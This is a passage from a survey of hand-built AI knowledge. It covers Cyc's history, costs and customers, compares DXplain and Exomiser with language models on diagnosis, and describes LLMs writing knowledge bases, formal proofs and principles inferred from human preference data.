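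To attract volunteers, Cycorp released part of the knowledge base for free as OpenCyc. The first version, in 2002, had 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. Researchers could also get ResearchCyc, a much larger version with an English dictionary and tools for parsing sentences. In 2005 the company added FACTory, an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, false or senseless and scored by agreeing with the majority. Lenat said that some players spent 50 hours a month on it, but Liu found no figure for how much knowledge it produced. The game was better suited to removing false statements than to finding missing ones, which Davis had argued were Cyc's main problem.

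The last version of OpenCyc came out in 2012, with 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, saying that the free version had diverged from the real one and that people mistook it for Cyc. Liu suspects a commercial motive, because the company had taken most of its manuals and tutorials offline between 2014 and 2016 as it turned to corporate customers. ResearchCyc closed around 2019. Old copies survive, but outsiders can no longer get a current version of any part of Cyc.

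### Done, but not learning

In March 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that one reason for selling Cyc more widely was its "doneness" (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*). He meant that most of the knowledge still to be added belonged to specialized fields such as finance or oncology. A year earlier he had estimated that Cyc was 95 percent of the way to the point where it could learn mostly on its own.

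It had still not reached that point in July 2023, when Lenat described the project for the last time. People were still doing the teaching, though software saved them labour. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, explain that people still checked every assertion by hand before it was added. One tool helped them generalise what they wrote, for example from "two horses don't share a leg" to "two physical objects don't share physical parts". Another flagged existing assertions that seemed to contradict the new one.

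Difficulty reading text held Cyc back, though Lenat had expected its common sense to make reading possible. In 2006 Cycorp tested a system that extracted statements from English text and used Cyc to check them. Human reviewers judged about half of the results correct. Adding such statements without human review would quickly fill a knowledge base with errors.

### What customers used it for

Liu's list of known customers includes the search engine Lycos, which used Cyc until 2001 to work out what users meant by ambiguous words. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline probably used it to manage a thesaurus of medical terms, and the bank Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems. Only two applications of Cyc have detailed public descriptions.

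Cycorp built a database on terrorism for the US government between 2004 and 2008. It held over 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. In 2003, *U.S. News & World Report* had reported that Cyc produced a scenario in which terrorists sent anthrax through the post, six months before somebody did. According to the same article, Cyc also produced one in which 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives attacked the Hoover Dam. Nobody has published a count of Cyc's good and bad predictions, so the anthrax success could easily be luck.

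The other application began in 2007 at the Cleveland Clinic, where researchers needed to find suitable patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). Cyc matched the words to fragments of CycL and discarded readings that made no medical sense. The doctor clicked on the fragments with the intended meaning, and Cyc combined them into a query, ran it on the clinic's records and displayed the reasoning for each answer.

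Lenat reported in 2019 that this had required 120,000 new assertions, or half a percent of the knowledge base. Cyc already had 95 percent of the assertions it used to answer the doctors' queries before the project began. This is the best public evidence that general knowledge saved work on a specialised job, but it is hard to interpret, because a few very general assertions about time or parts of the body could have been used in nearly every answer. It also doesn't show that a program built only for the clinic would have needed the other 24 million assertions.

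Lenat and Marcus describe a second project with the clinic that required more reasoning from Cyc. Databases of patients' genomes had produced many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them probably meaningless. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. In their example, the mutation lies next to a gene, the gene produces a protein, the protein speeds up a reaction, and about ten steps later the patient's bones weaken early. Such a chain usually implied something else that researchers could look up, such as slightly raised vitamin D, so an overseer could test the explanation without trusting Cyc. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of the chains passed this test.

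Some former employees doubted how much common sense contributed to the paid work. In an online discussion that Liu quotes, one suspected that clients' experts were often building a special-purpose solution "the hard way inside of Cyc". Another described programmers working late to hand-code answers that Lenat believed the system derived from general principles. Liu calls these stories unverified rumours, and the former employees, who may have been disgruntled, saw only some of the projects. But at a 2018 meeting of expert system pioneers, a speaker from Cycorp also described the company as effectively "the last surviving large expert system company".

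### Eight minutes an assertion

Liu puts the totals for Cyc at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The averages are easy to work out:

$200 million ÷ 30 million = about $7 per assertion

2,000 person-years × 2,000 hours = 4 million hours

4 million hours ÷ 30 million = 8 minutes per assertion

The labour figure is fairly solid, since Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years. The amount of money spent is less certain. Cycorp claims on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the decade before the company existed. By Lenat's count, the project had used only 100 person-years by then, which would mean a cost of $1 million per person-year. In 2002, Stanford Magazine reported that the whole project had cost $60 million up to that time.

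Lenat also estimated that writing one rule by hand took about 80 minutes, including getting the knowledge out of somebody's head and testing and debugging the rule. At that rate, 4 million hours would produce 3 million rules. Writing 30 million would take 20,000 person-years, ten times what the project had. The true shortfall is larger, because many of the project's hours went into programming the inference engine and serving customers.

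The growth of the knowledge base over time shows where the mismatch arises.

| Year | Assertions (approximate) | Person-years so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | 600 |
| 2015 | 15 million | not reported |
| 2017 | 24.5 million | not reported |
| 2022–2023 | 30 million | 2,000 |

Between 1995 and 2002 the project used 500 person-years and gained half a million assertions, or two hours of work per assertion. This is a plausible pace for people who write rules by hand and also have software to build, though the count is rough because the team sometimes deleted redundant entries. From 2002 onwards it gained 28.5 million assertions in 1,400 person-years, or about six minutes each. Writing by hand is least plausible for the jump between 2015 and 2017. Cycorp never had more than about 200 employees, and if all 200 had done nothing but write assertions for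 those two years, they would have had five minutes for each.

(Liu's own estimate is that the cost fell from $5 per assertion before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Those figures are hard to reconcile with an overall average of $7, but they also point to a sharp drop.)

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc contains tens of millions of "hand-authored assertions", almost all of them general rules of thumb, and that Cyc looks up ordinary facts in outside databases when it needs them. This contradicts the obvious explanation for the extra speed, which is that most of the 30 million are not hand-made rules. Better tools could explain some of the extra speed, but to explain all of it they would have had to make the work more than ten times faster. In 2010 Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran reported that a trained user of ResearchCyc could need several minutes just to choose the right microtheory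 for an assertion.

There is also good evidence that some of Cyc's content was not written one assertion at a time. Cycorp says on its website that it has automated tools for importing other organisations' ontologies (formal lists of concepts and the relations between them) and usually copies their contents into the knowledge base. Lenat and Marcus write that the team pointed Cyc to the standard biological classification of living things. The team then added a single rule, like the one about occupations, instead of writing roughly a hundred million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

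Even assertions that people type can be very quick to enter. On the terrorism project, a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 an hour by filling in forms. Cyc also now has about 1.5 million concepts, each of which needs a place in the hierarchy. OpenCyc had nearly nine facts per concept, most of them giving that place. If the full system has the same ratio, its concepts would account for about 13 million assertions.

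So the total of 30 million probably combines at most a few million carefully written rules with a much larger number of short statements that people imported or entered quickly. Cycorp has never published a breakdown. Short statements can be useful, but the total greatly overstates how much common sense people wrote out by hand.

### Lenat's last defence of Cyc

Lenat and Marcus argue that people should be able to trust an AI system when mistakes could have serious consequences, and that this requires the system to explain its reasoning and give a source for every piece of knowledge it used. They illustrate how Cyc does this with the question of whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

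Cyc needs six pieces of common sense to conclude that a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. People love their children, and a daughter is one of their children. A first step is a significant achievement. Someone who sees an event knows who did what. People are happy when someone they love achieves something significant, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with the six statements until it reaches a contradiction. These steps explain the conclusion, and Cyc can translate them into stiff but readable English.

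A reader can inspect every step of Cyc's reasoning, but each premise is only usually true. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A reader could therefore approve every step and still reach a wrong conclusion. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong, and suggest being suspicious of any conclusion that has no parallel in anything people have written.

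They are also open about how hard it was to make Cyc fast. Stephen Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Lenat at first seemed to think the main problem was searching for correct inferences. Cyc had a general theorem prover for this, meant as a last resort when its specialised reasoners failed. The team eventually noticed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They quietly turned it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

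Cyc now depends on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. When Cyc is too slow on a new task, the team shows its long chain of reasoning to experts who can do the task quickly and asks how they avoid so many steps. The answer often becomes a new reasoner. The team is still interviewing experts, as the builders of earlier expert systems did, but these interviews are about how to reason rather than which facts are true. A new application can therefore need new programming as well as new knowledge.

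Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc is often too slow, that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that the chatbots of 2023 handled language better. They therefore propose combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc would check the model's statements and supply the reasoning, and the model would translate English into CycL so that Cyc could finally learn from text. They had asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object. They thought Cyc might repair such drafts more easily than it could translate the English unaided.

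Lenat died on August 31, 2023, a month after the date on the paper. In 2026 Cycorp was still selling software, including a product that plans hospital staffing, directs the flow of patients and predicts what care they will need after discharge. Cycorp claims on its *Hospital Advisor* page that the predictions are 90 percent accurate from six hours after the start, but it doesn't cite a study or define a correct prediction. The number means little without a comparison, because in a hospital where 85 percent of patients simply go home, a program that always predicted "home" would be 85 percent accurate.

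### Liu's verdict and the missing tests

Liu concludes that Cyc has failed, arguing that it never learned by itself, shows no sign of general intelligence, and has known applications that do the same kind of work as ordinary expert systems and database software from companies such as Oracle and IBM. Liu also finds a near-contradiction in the final plan. Lenat had long argued that nobody can understand English without common sense, and that a neural network trained from scratch could not acquire any. If so, such a network should not be able to translate English into CycL, yet by 2023 Lenat hoped that one would. The objection fails if the translations can be rough and Cyc can correct them. Even then, the plan abandons the original idea that common sense written by hand would make reading possible.

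The public record supports the first part of Liu's verdict well. The dates Lenat set for self-directed learning passed, and his last paper describes people checking each assertion. The claim that Cyc's common sense gave customers nothing special has much weaker support. Intelligence agencies and banks rarely publish evaluations of their software, and Liu could not have seen most of the work. Cycorp did not reply when Liu wrote to ask about its size, its hospital customers and any test results.

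Cycorp's secrecy weakens the defence at least as much. Marcus himself complained in a 2015 article with Davis that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. His 2023 paper with Lenat explains Cyc's design in detail but gives no scores. For decades Lenat used sentences with ambiguous pronouns, like the one about the police and the demonstrators, as the test of real understanding. Researchers turned such sentences into a standard benchmark, but Liu could find no result for Cyc on it. Cycorp had strong commercial reasons to publish a good result, so the lack of one is some evidence against Cyc, though a small company with paying customers might also have seen no point in publishing one.

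The most useful experiment would run one of Cyc's applications with and without the general knowledge and compare the number of correct answers. Only Cycorp could do that with the current system, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, it never has.

In 2025, Vinay Chaudhri, who had worked on SRI's system for Project Halo, and many colleagues proposed building an open successor to Cyc. Their paper, *A Community-driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI*, grew out of a workshop with over 50 researchers. They think AI still needs a broad store of knowledge that people can verify, even with language models. They propose building it from separate modules by many contributors, with shared conventions for combining them and practical applications to show whether a module helps. Outsiders could then run the comparison that Cycorp has not published. The contributors would still have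 to keep the modules correct, and OpenCyc's history suggests that volunteers may not do this for long unless someone pays them.

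## Language models compared with hand-built knowledge, and used to write it, 2019 to 2026

Lenat's test of understanding was whether a system could resolve ambiguous pronouns. Cycorp never published a score for Cyc on this test, but other researchers published scores for language models. By 2019 the best models resolved about 90 percent of the pronouns in the standard set.

### The Winograd schemas

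In 2011, Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test made of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar sentence about demonstrators in 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers. Levesque wanted questions that people would find easy and that a program could not answer by counting which words occur together. At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58 percent of the questions right.

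A language model can take the test without any rule about containers. It has learned from a huge amount of text to estimate how probable a sequence of words is. The tester replaces "it" with "the trophy" in one copy of the sentence and "the suitcase" in another, and counts the more probable version as the model's answer. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google used this method to get about 64 percent of a standard set of 273 questions right. A year later Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI gave a model extra training on about 40,000 similar questions written by online workers, and it reached 90 percent, a few points below what people score.

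Some of the questions were easier than Levesque had intended. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a model only needs to have learned that "lions" and "predators" often appear together. Sakaguchi's team used an algorithm to remove questions with such giveaways from their own larger set, WinoGrande. Their best model got 79 percent of the remaining questions right, against 94 percent for people, and larger models have since closed much of that gap. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and others accepted that language models had beaten the test, but doubted that beating it required common sense.

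The test also produces only two probabilities and no reason for the answer, so a person who disagrees has no premise to dispute. Cyc's six statements about the smiling parent were slow and expensive to write, but a reader can reject any one of them.

### DXplain against two chatbots

Hand-written knowledge ought to compare better with language models in a speciality where people have maintained it for decades. One example is DXplain, one of the four diagnostic programs that Berner and colleagues tested in 1994. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that developed it, dates it to 1984. It now has over 2,680 disease profiles, about five times as many as INTERNIST-1 had in 1982.

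Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared DXplain with the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases from real patients. To their knowledge, the cases had never been published, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Each model received the text of a case and a request for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain can't read text, so three physicians marked the findings in each case. Two members of DXplain's team, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated the findings that at least two physicians had marked into the program's vocabulary.

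| Correct diagnosis (36 cases) | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 25, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Among the first 25, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| Among the first 5, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

DXplain did best in each row, but with so few cases, none of the differences was statistically significant. Feldman and colleagues work in the laboratory that develops DXplain, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The study is decent evidence that a hand-built program could still keep up with general-purpose chatbots in early 2024, but it provides little evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

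The reasons for DXplain's misses are more informative than the ranking. In one case, the profile of the patient's disease did not list a particular abnormal protein, the kind of omission Myers had found troublesome in INTERNIST-1. In another, a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had been in pain for three weeks, and the profile gave that duration too much weight against the diagnosis. In several others, the findings were vague, such as fever and anaemia, and the program ranked common diseases above the rare one the patient had. Forty years of maintenance had not removed errors of the first two kinds, though such errors are easy to correct once someone notices them.

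Each physician had marked all the findings in a case and, separately, the ones that mattered for the diagnosis. They nearly always agreed about what the findings were, but much less about which ones mattered. In a sample of the cases, only 20 percent of the findings that any physician considered relevant were marked as relevant by all three, and half were marked by only one. When DXplain received only the findings that at least two physicians considered relevant, along with the laboratory results, its score fell from 72 to 64 percent. The physicians had apparently left out some details that the program could use.

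Feldman and colleagues also suggested combining both kinds of system, because they failed on different patients. DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version of the test, and each language model found four of those nine. Together, the three systems listed the right diagnosis at least once for 33 of the 36 patients.

### A leak in the rare-disease benchmark

A much larger comparison seemed to favour written knowledge more clearly. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with Exomiser on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser is a program that compares a patient's findings with disease profiles that people have compiled from medical papers. It received the findings as codes from a standard vocabulary, while the language models received the same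 findings in sentences. Exomiser ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.5 percent of cases, and the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6 percent.

However, the people who compile the disease profiles read the same papers that the test cases come from. If a paper describes one child with a very rare disease, the child's symptoms can become both a test case and part of the disease's profile. That makes the case easier for a program that matches patients to profiles. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, measured this overlap in a later version of the same collection. About three quarters of the cases had some overlap. For a fifth of them, the entire profile of the correct disease came from the patient's own paper.

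Every entry in the profiles cites its source, so Jiang and colleagues could delete the entries based only on the paper describing that test patient and rerun the test. When they did this with Phenomizer, an older program that uses profiles from the same database, the share of cases in which it ranked the right disease first fell from 44.8 to 12.2 percent. They did not rerun the test with Exomiser, so nobody knows how much of its lead would remain.

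The lower figure may underestimate everyday performance, because the deletions left some diseases with no profile at all. The correction is also one-sided, because the language models may have trained on the same papers, and an experimenter can't remove a paper from a trained model as easily as from a database. Written knowledge has an advantage here, since outsiders could find and measure the flaw in the benchmark because somebody had recorded where each statement came from.

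Jiang and colleagues then trained a small network to decide, for each patient, how to weight Phenomizer's list against a language model's. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the combination ranked the right disease first in 21.8 percent of the test cases. For 90.8 percent of the combination's correct diagnoses, a doctor could still inspect which of the patient's findings matched the disease's written profile. These matches are evidence for the diagnosis, but if it came from the language model, they may have had little to do with how the model produced it.

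Newer language models that specialise in medicine seem to do better than the written profiles, though the evidence varies in quality. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* that their model, RaDaR, outperformed Exomiser on the cases Reese and colleagues collected, putting the right disease among its first five suggestions 48.2 percent of the time. In the original test, Exomiser put the right disease in its first three suggestions in 46.3 percent of cases and in its first ten in 58.5 percent. Its score for the first five must lie between those figures and could easily be higher than RaDaR's, so the claimed lead probably depends on how each team ran and scored the programs. In *RareCollab* (2026), another system built around language models improved on Exomiser's results by 20 to 27 percent.

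RaDaR's results on hospital records are harder to dismiss. At three Chinese hospitals, it listed the right disease for 67, 73 and 84 percent of patients when it had their full notes, but for 35, 29 and 56 percent when it had only a list of coded findings. The format may explain part of the drop, since Chen and colleagues had designed the model for ordinary text. But they also found in individual cases that the coding had introduced mistakes and left out important details. Programs like MYCIN and DXplain can use only facts that somebody has already translated into their vocabulary, and these results give some idea of how much information can be lost in that translation.

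Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 76 physicians diagnosed five cases each. Those who could use RaDaR as well as the internet scored 21 percentage points higher than those who had only the internet. In 2026, however, Mass General Brigham researchers tested 21 language models and found that they were getting better at naming the disease from full information but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

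### Getting a model to write the facts down

Language models could answer many questions that Cyc's builders had thought would need written knowledge, so researchers tried using the models to write that knowledge. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a few examples written by people and asked it for more statements about everyday events, such as what a person would need to do before learning to type fast. GPT-3 wrote about 6.5 million, roughly ten times as many as a comparable collection written by people.

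Human judges accepted 78.5 percent of a sample of GPT-3's statements, compared with 86.8 percent of the handwritten ones. West and colleagues then had people label 10,000 of GPT-3's statements as good or bad, and used the labels to train a second model, called a critic, to filter the rest. On its strict setting, the critic kept about 2.5 million statements, more than the handwritten collection contained, and the judges accepted 96.4 percent of them.

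If 78.5 percent of the original 6.5 million statements were acceptable, there were about 5.1 million good ones, and only 2.4 million of those survived the filtering. The critic therefore removed more than half of the good statements along with nearly all the bad ones.

Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, tried to extract as much as possible of the factual knowledge in one model. They first asked GPT-4o mini for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush in the form of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They then asked about the people, places and organisations mentioned in the answers, and repeated the process. The result, GPTKB, contained 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects. The team later built a version from GPT-4.1 that had 100 million triples and cost $14,000, or about one cent for every 70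 triples, compared with about $7 per assertion for Cyc.

That makes a triple about 50,000 times cheaper, but most of GPTKB consists of particular facts, such as where somebody was born, which Cyc's builders preferred to look up in outside databases. GPTKB is also much less reliable. When Hu and colleagues checked a sample of the first version against web search results, they could confirm only about a third of the triples. Most of the rest were plausible, but the search results didn't settle whether they were true.

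GPTKB also contains contradictions, because the model generates facts about each subject separately. One person's entry can name a spouse whose own entry names someone else. The same relation can also appear under several names, so the team later had to merge names that seemed to mean the same thing.

### A model writes a knowledge base in Prolog

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set out to build expert systems in this way. Their program asks a language model for concepts related to a topic, and then for concepts related to those. It translates the answers into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, in which the authorship of Hamlet might look like this:

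```
written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare).
```

A Prolog engine can combine such facts by backward chaining, much as MYCIN did with its rules. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that producing about 25,000 facts would take an hour and cost $10.50. Going one level further from the original topic would produce about 750,000 facts for $325.

They generated knowledge bases on 25 famous topics in history, literature and philosophy, took 10 random lines from each and checked them against encyclopedias and academic sources. Two of the 250 lines from Claude Sonnet 3.7 were wrong, an accuracy of 99.2 percent. GPT-4.1 had one error. These scores are excellent, but the topics were easy. Any language model's training data will include a great deal about Plato and the French Revolution, and a line stating only that two concepts are related is rarely false.

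Checking the facts automatically was difficult. Garrido-Merchán and Puente compared 76 facts with Wikidata, a large public database, and their program could confirm only 36. It marked another 26 as contradicted, but they checked these by hand and found that the program was wrong about 24. For example, it had looked up the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. Most of the remaining facts were missing from Wikidata.

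A person still has to check the facts, which now takes far more work than writing them. At one minute per fact, checking 25,000 would take 417 hours. Someone could check a sample instead, but at 99.2 percent accuracy the whole knowledge base would contain about 200 errors, and a sample would reveal only a few of them. The sample is enough to decide whether to trust the knowledge base in general, but a user still wouldn't know whether the particular fact behind an answer was one of the 200 errors.

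The results also hardly qualify as expert systems. A physician could act on PUFF's Rule 31, but a list of concepts related to Plato doesn't help anyone make a decision. To test whether the knowledge bases worked, Garrido-Merchán and Puente loaded 25 of them into a Prolog engine and ran one simple query on each. This showed that the code ran, but didn't test whether the engine would reach correct conclusions from the facts or whether important facts were missing.

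### Questioning experts with and without a model

A language model can write about Plato because thousands of people have already written about him. When only a few engineers or doctors know something, somebody still has to ask them, and two methods from 2026 are intended to make that questioning more productive.

The first uses a language model to question the expert. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a dialogue that begins with the expert stating what they believe about a subject. The model looks for statements that conflict or leave something unclear, and challenges the expert about them. The expert can withdraw a statement, refine it or reject the challenge. If the expert accepts that one statement commits them to another, the program records this as an inference in a formal logic and keeps the exchange that led to it. The model can't add anything to the knowledge base without the expert's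 agreement, so a mistaken challenge only wastes a little time.

Allen tried this on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from, with an expert who had helped edit the standard. The passage defines an "entity" as a thing with some fixed aspects, and the model generated a question about what happens when an entity changes. The expert answered that what counts as fixed depends on the context, and this answer became part of the knowledge base. The session produced seven challenges and nine inferences, and the expert withdrew one statement that turned out to be wrong. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that the people behind the standard had argued about, according to a history based on 8,820 of their emails and 152 conference calls.

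That is a good result for one short session, but the standard dates from 2013, and the model's training data may well have included discussion of those arguments. An expert whose knowledge had never been published would be a harder test. Allen also notes that the method can't find a gap that neither the expert nor the model identifies. The expert answers only the challenges that the model raises.

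With Elenchus, as with ripple-down rules, the expert only has to respond to something specific. But Elenchus checks the expert's statements only against one another, while ripple-down rules start from a real case that the program got wrong.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, went back to conversations between an expert and a knowledge engineer, who listens for steps the expert has skipped and asks about them. Sometimes the engineer changes an assumption the expert has not mentioned and asks what would follow. Zou and Xu edit transcripts of the recordings into written accounts of the expert's reasoning, not into rules. The accounts are meant as training material for language models.

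They tested the method on themselves, using judgments about how to write fiction. Xu, the expert, produced 20 accounts in conversation with Zou and wrote another 20 alone. Three language models then scored all 40 from 1 to 5, with no indication of how each was produced.

| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural course of reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
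| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Assumptions tested with "what if" questions | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Information for the length | 3.02 | 4.07 |

The huge difference in the first row follows almost by definition, because the scale gave higher scores for hesitation and self-correction, which the transcript editors deliberately kept and most people remove when they write. The conversation made no difference in the third row, which matters more to anyone trying to write out an expert's judgment, because the main reason for having a knowledge engineer is to bring out unstated premises. Zou and Xu suggest that their scale may have been faulty, or that Xu was already good at stating premises. It is impossible to tell from one pair of people, who also invented the method.

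The judges also could not know whether an account described how Xu had actually reached a judgment. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would probably have sounded natural too, although they were wrong about why they had made their choices.

### When a machine can do the checking

In software verification, checking has become easy as well. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported on a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof establishes that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Work of this kind used to take people years, and the proof for seL4, the core of an operating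 system, took 20 person-years.

A proof checker checks every step of a proof Claude writes and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust Claude or read most of what it wrote. A model can therefore make any number of bad attempts. People still have to decide what to prove and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, a software library can be free of memory errors and still compute the wrong answer if nobody asked for a proof that the answer is right.

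No program can check a medical rule in the same way. A proof checker could confirm that "emphysema" follows from Rule 31 and a patient's readings, but not that patients with those readings have emphysema. For that, someone has to compare the rule with patients whose diagnoses are known. A model can now write a thousand such rules in minutes, but the effort needed to check them against patients hasn't fallen nearly as much, especially for rare diseases, where there may be only a handful of patients.

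Checking rules for consistency can be partly automated. If all the rules use the same terms, a reasoning program can search for contradictions, but a person still has to decide which of two conflicting rules is wrong. GPTKB has many names for the same relation, which makes even the search difficult.

Missing knowledge is the hardest of these problems to detect automatically, because there is no written entry to check. The gap in DXplain's profile was discovered when the program failed on a patient whose diagnosis was already known. Feldman and colleagues propose asking language models to justify the diagnoses that DXplain missed, so that its developers can see what to add. This should work as long as the model and the knowledge base have different gaps. It would not have helped with the three patients whose diagnosis none of the systems listed.

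## Attempts to write learned judgment as explicit criteria, 2023 to 2026

GPTKB lists facts that a language model has learned, such as where somebody was born. Language models also make judgments, such as ranking one answer to a medical question above another, and a list of facts doesn't show how they make them. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways of putting such judgments into words that people can check.

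A written account of a judgment can agree with the judgment, be faithful to its cause, or be easy to check, and it can do one without the others. Goldberg's weighted sums reproduced much of what the clinical psychologists decided, but nobody knew whether the psychologists thought that way. Cyc's chemistry justifications followed its actual reasoning, but some were hard to check because they ran to more than 16 pages. What each experiment shows therefore depends on which of these the researchers measured.

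### Principles that fit people's choices

Companies train language models partly on people's choices of the better of two answers to the same request. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. The data record the choice but not the reason for it. In constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write a short list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, looking for principles that would explain choices people had already made.

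Their program shows a language model one pair of answers at a time, tells it which one a person chose, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each of these to the pairs, and the program keeps the principles that most often lead the model to the person's choice. This is rule induction, as in the soybean study, except that the rules are English sentences and a language model has to interpret them.

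To test a list of principles, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and asked the model to predict choices that the program had not used. The test showed little on ordinary data, because GPT-4o already shared most people's preferences and did about as well without the list. So they reversed every choice, making the rejected answer the "better" one. Principles drawn from 65 examples raised the share of reversed choices that GPT-4o matched from 27 to 66 percent, and in a larger test the share rose from 34 to 61 percent. Guessing would match 50 percent. The principles clearly carried information, but the model using them still got at least a third of the choices wrong.

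The method also revealed unintended habits. On AlpacaEval, a standard collection of such choices, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12 percent of the pairs, but it picked the winning answer in 73 percent of those. On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, a preference for overly long answers fitted 57 percent of the choices it applied to. Few people would give either as their reason, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned position. But Findeis and colleagues' score measures only agreement with the choices, and they caution that a principle can fit the choices without having caused them, and that quite different lists of principles may fit equally well.

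Clifford, Amir and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), using six language models and three collections of choices. Given a list of 30 principles, a model reproduced 64.5 percent of new choices on average. Rewriting weak principles, using examples of their correct and incorrect predictions, raised the average to only 65.5 percent.

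They also found that a list of principles still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a list favours brevity, politeness and accuracy. Answer A is shorter and more polite, and answer B corrects a factual mistake. If each principle counts as one vote, A wins by two to one. If the principle with the best record decides, B may win. The list doesn't specify which method to use, so a language model applying it has to use some method of its own. When Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists by majority vote and by a language model, the two methods picked the same answer only 73 percent of the time. MYCIN's rules left out the strategy of the diagnosis, but the program did have a fixed formula for combining the rules.

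The rewritten principles helped a simple majority vote reproduce 64.6 percent of the choices, nearly as many as the language model did, and the two methods agreed 78 percent of the time. The last step is therefore easy to check, since anyone can count votes. The votes themselves are less reliable. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they disagreed about which answer it favoured in about 27 percent of cases. When a single model judged the same pair again, its verdict changed in about 20 percent of cases.

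Decision trees of the kind ID3 builds did worse than voting. Clifford and colleagues help explain why by proving that a tree needs at least 2^((*d* − 1)/2) end points to reproduce exactly a majority vote over *d* principles, where *d* is odd. For 29 principles that is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. A tree small enough to read therefore can't express such a vote, even though the voting rule takes only one sentence to state.

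### HealthBench and the doctors who graded it

Researchers can ask experts to write criteria instead of inferring them from choices. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, each worth a number of points. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

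In a made-up example, a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric awards 7 points for advising prompt medical care and 3 for asking the baby's age, and deducts 6 for recommending aspirin. An answer that advises prompt care but recommends aspirin and doesn't ask the baby's age gets 1 point out of 10. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A reader who doubts the total can look up the criterion responsible, which is much easier than disputing a single overall mark.

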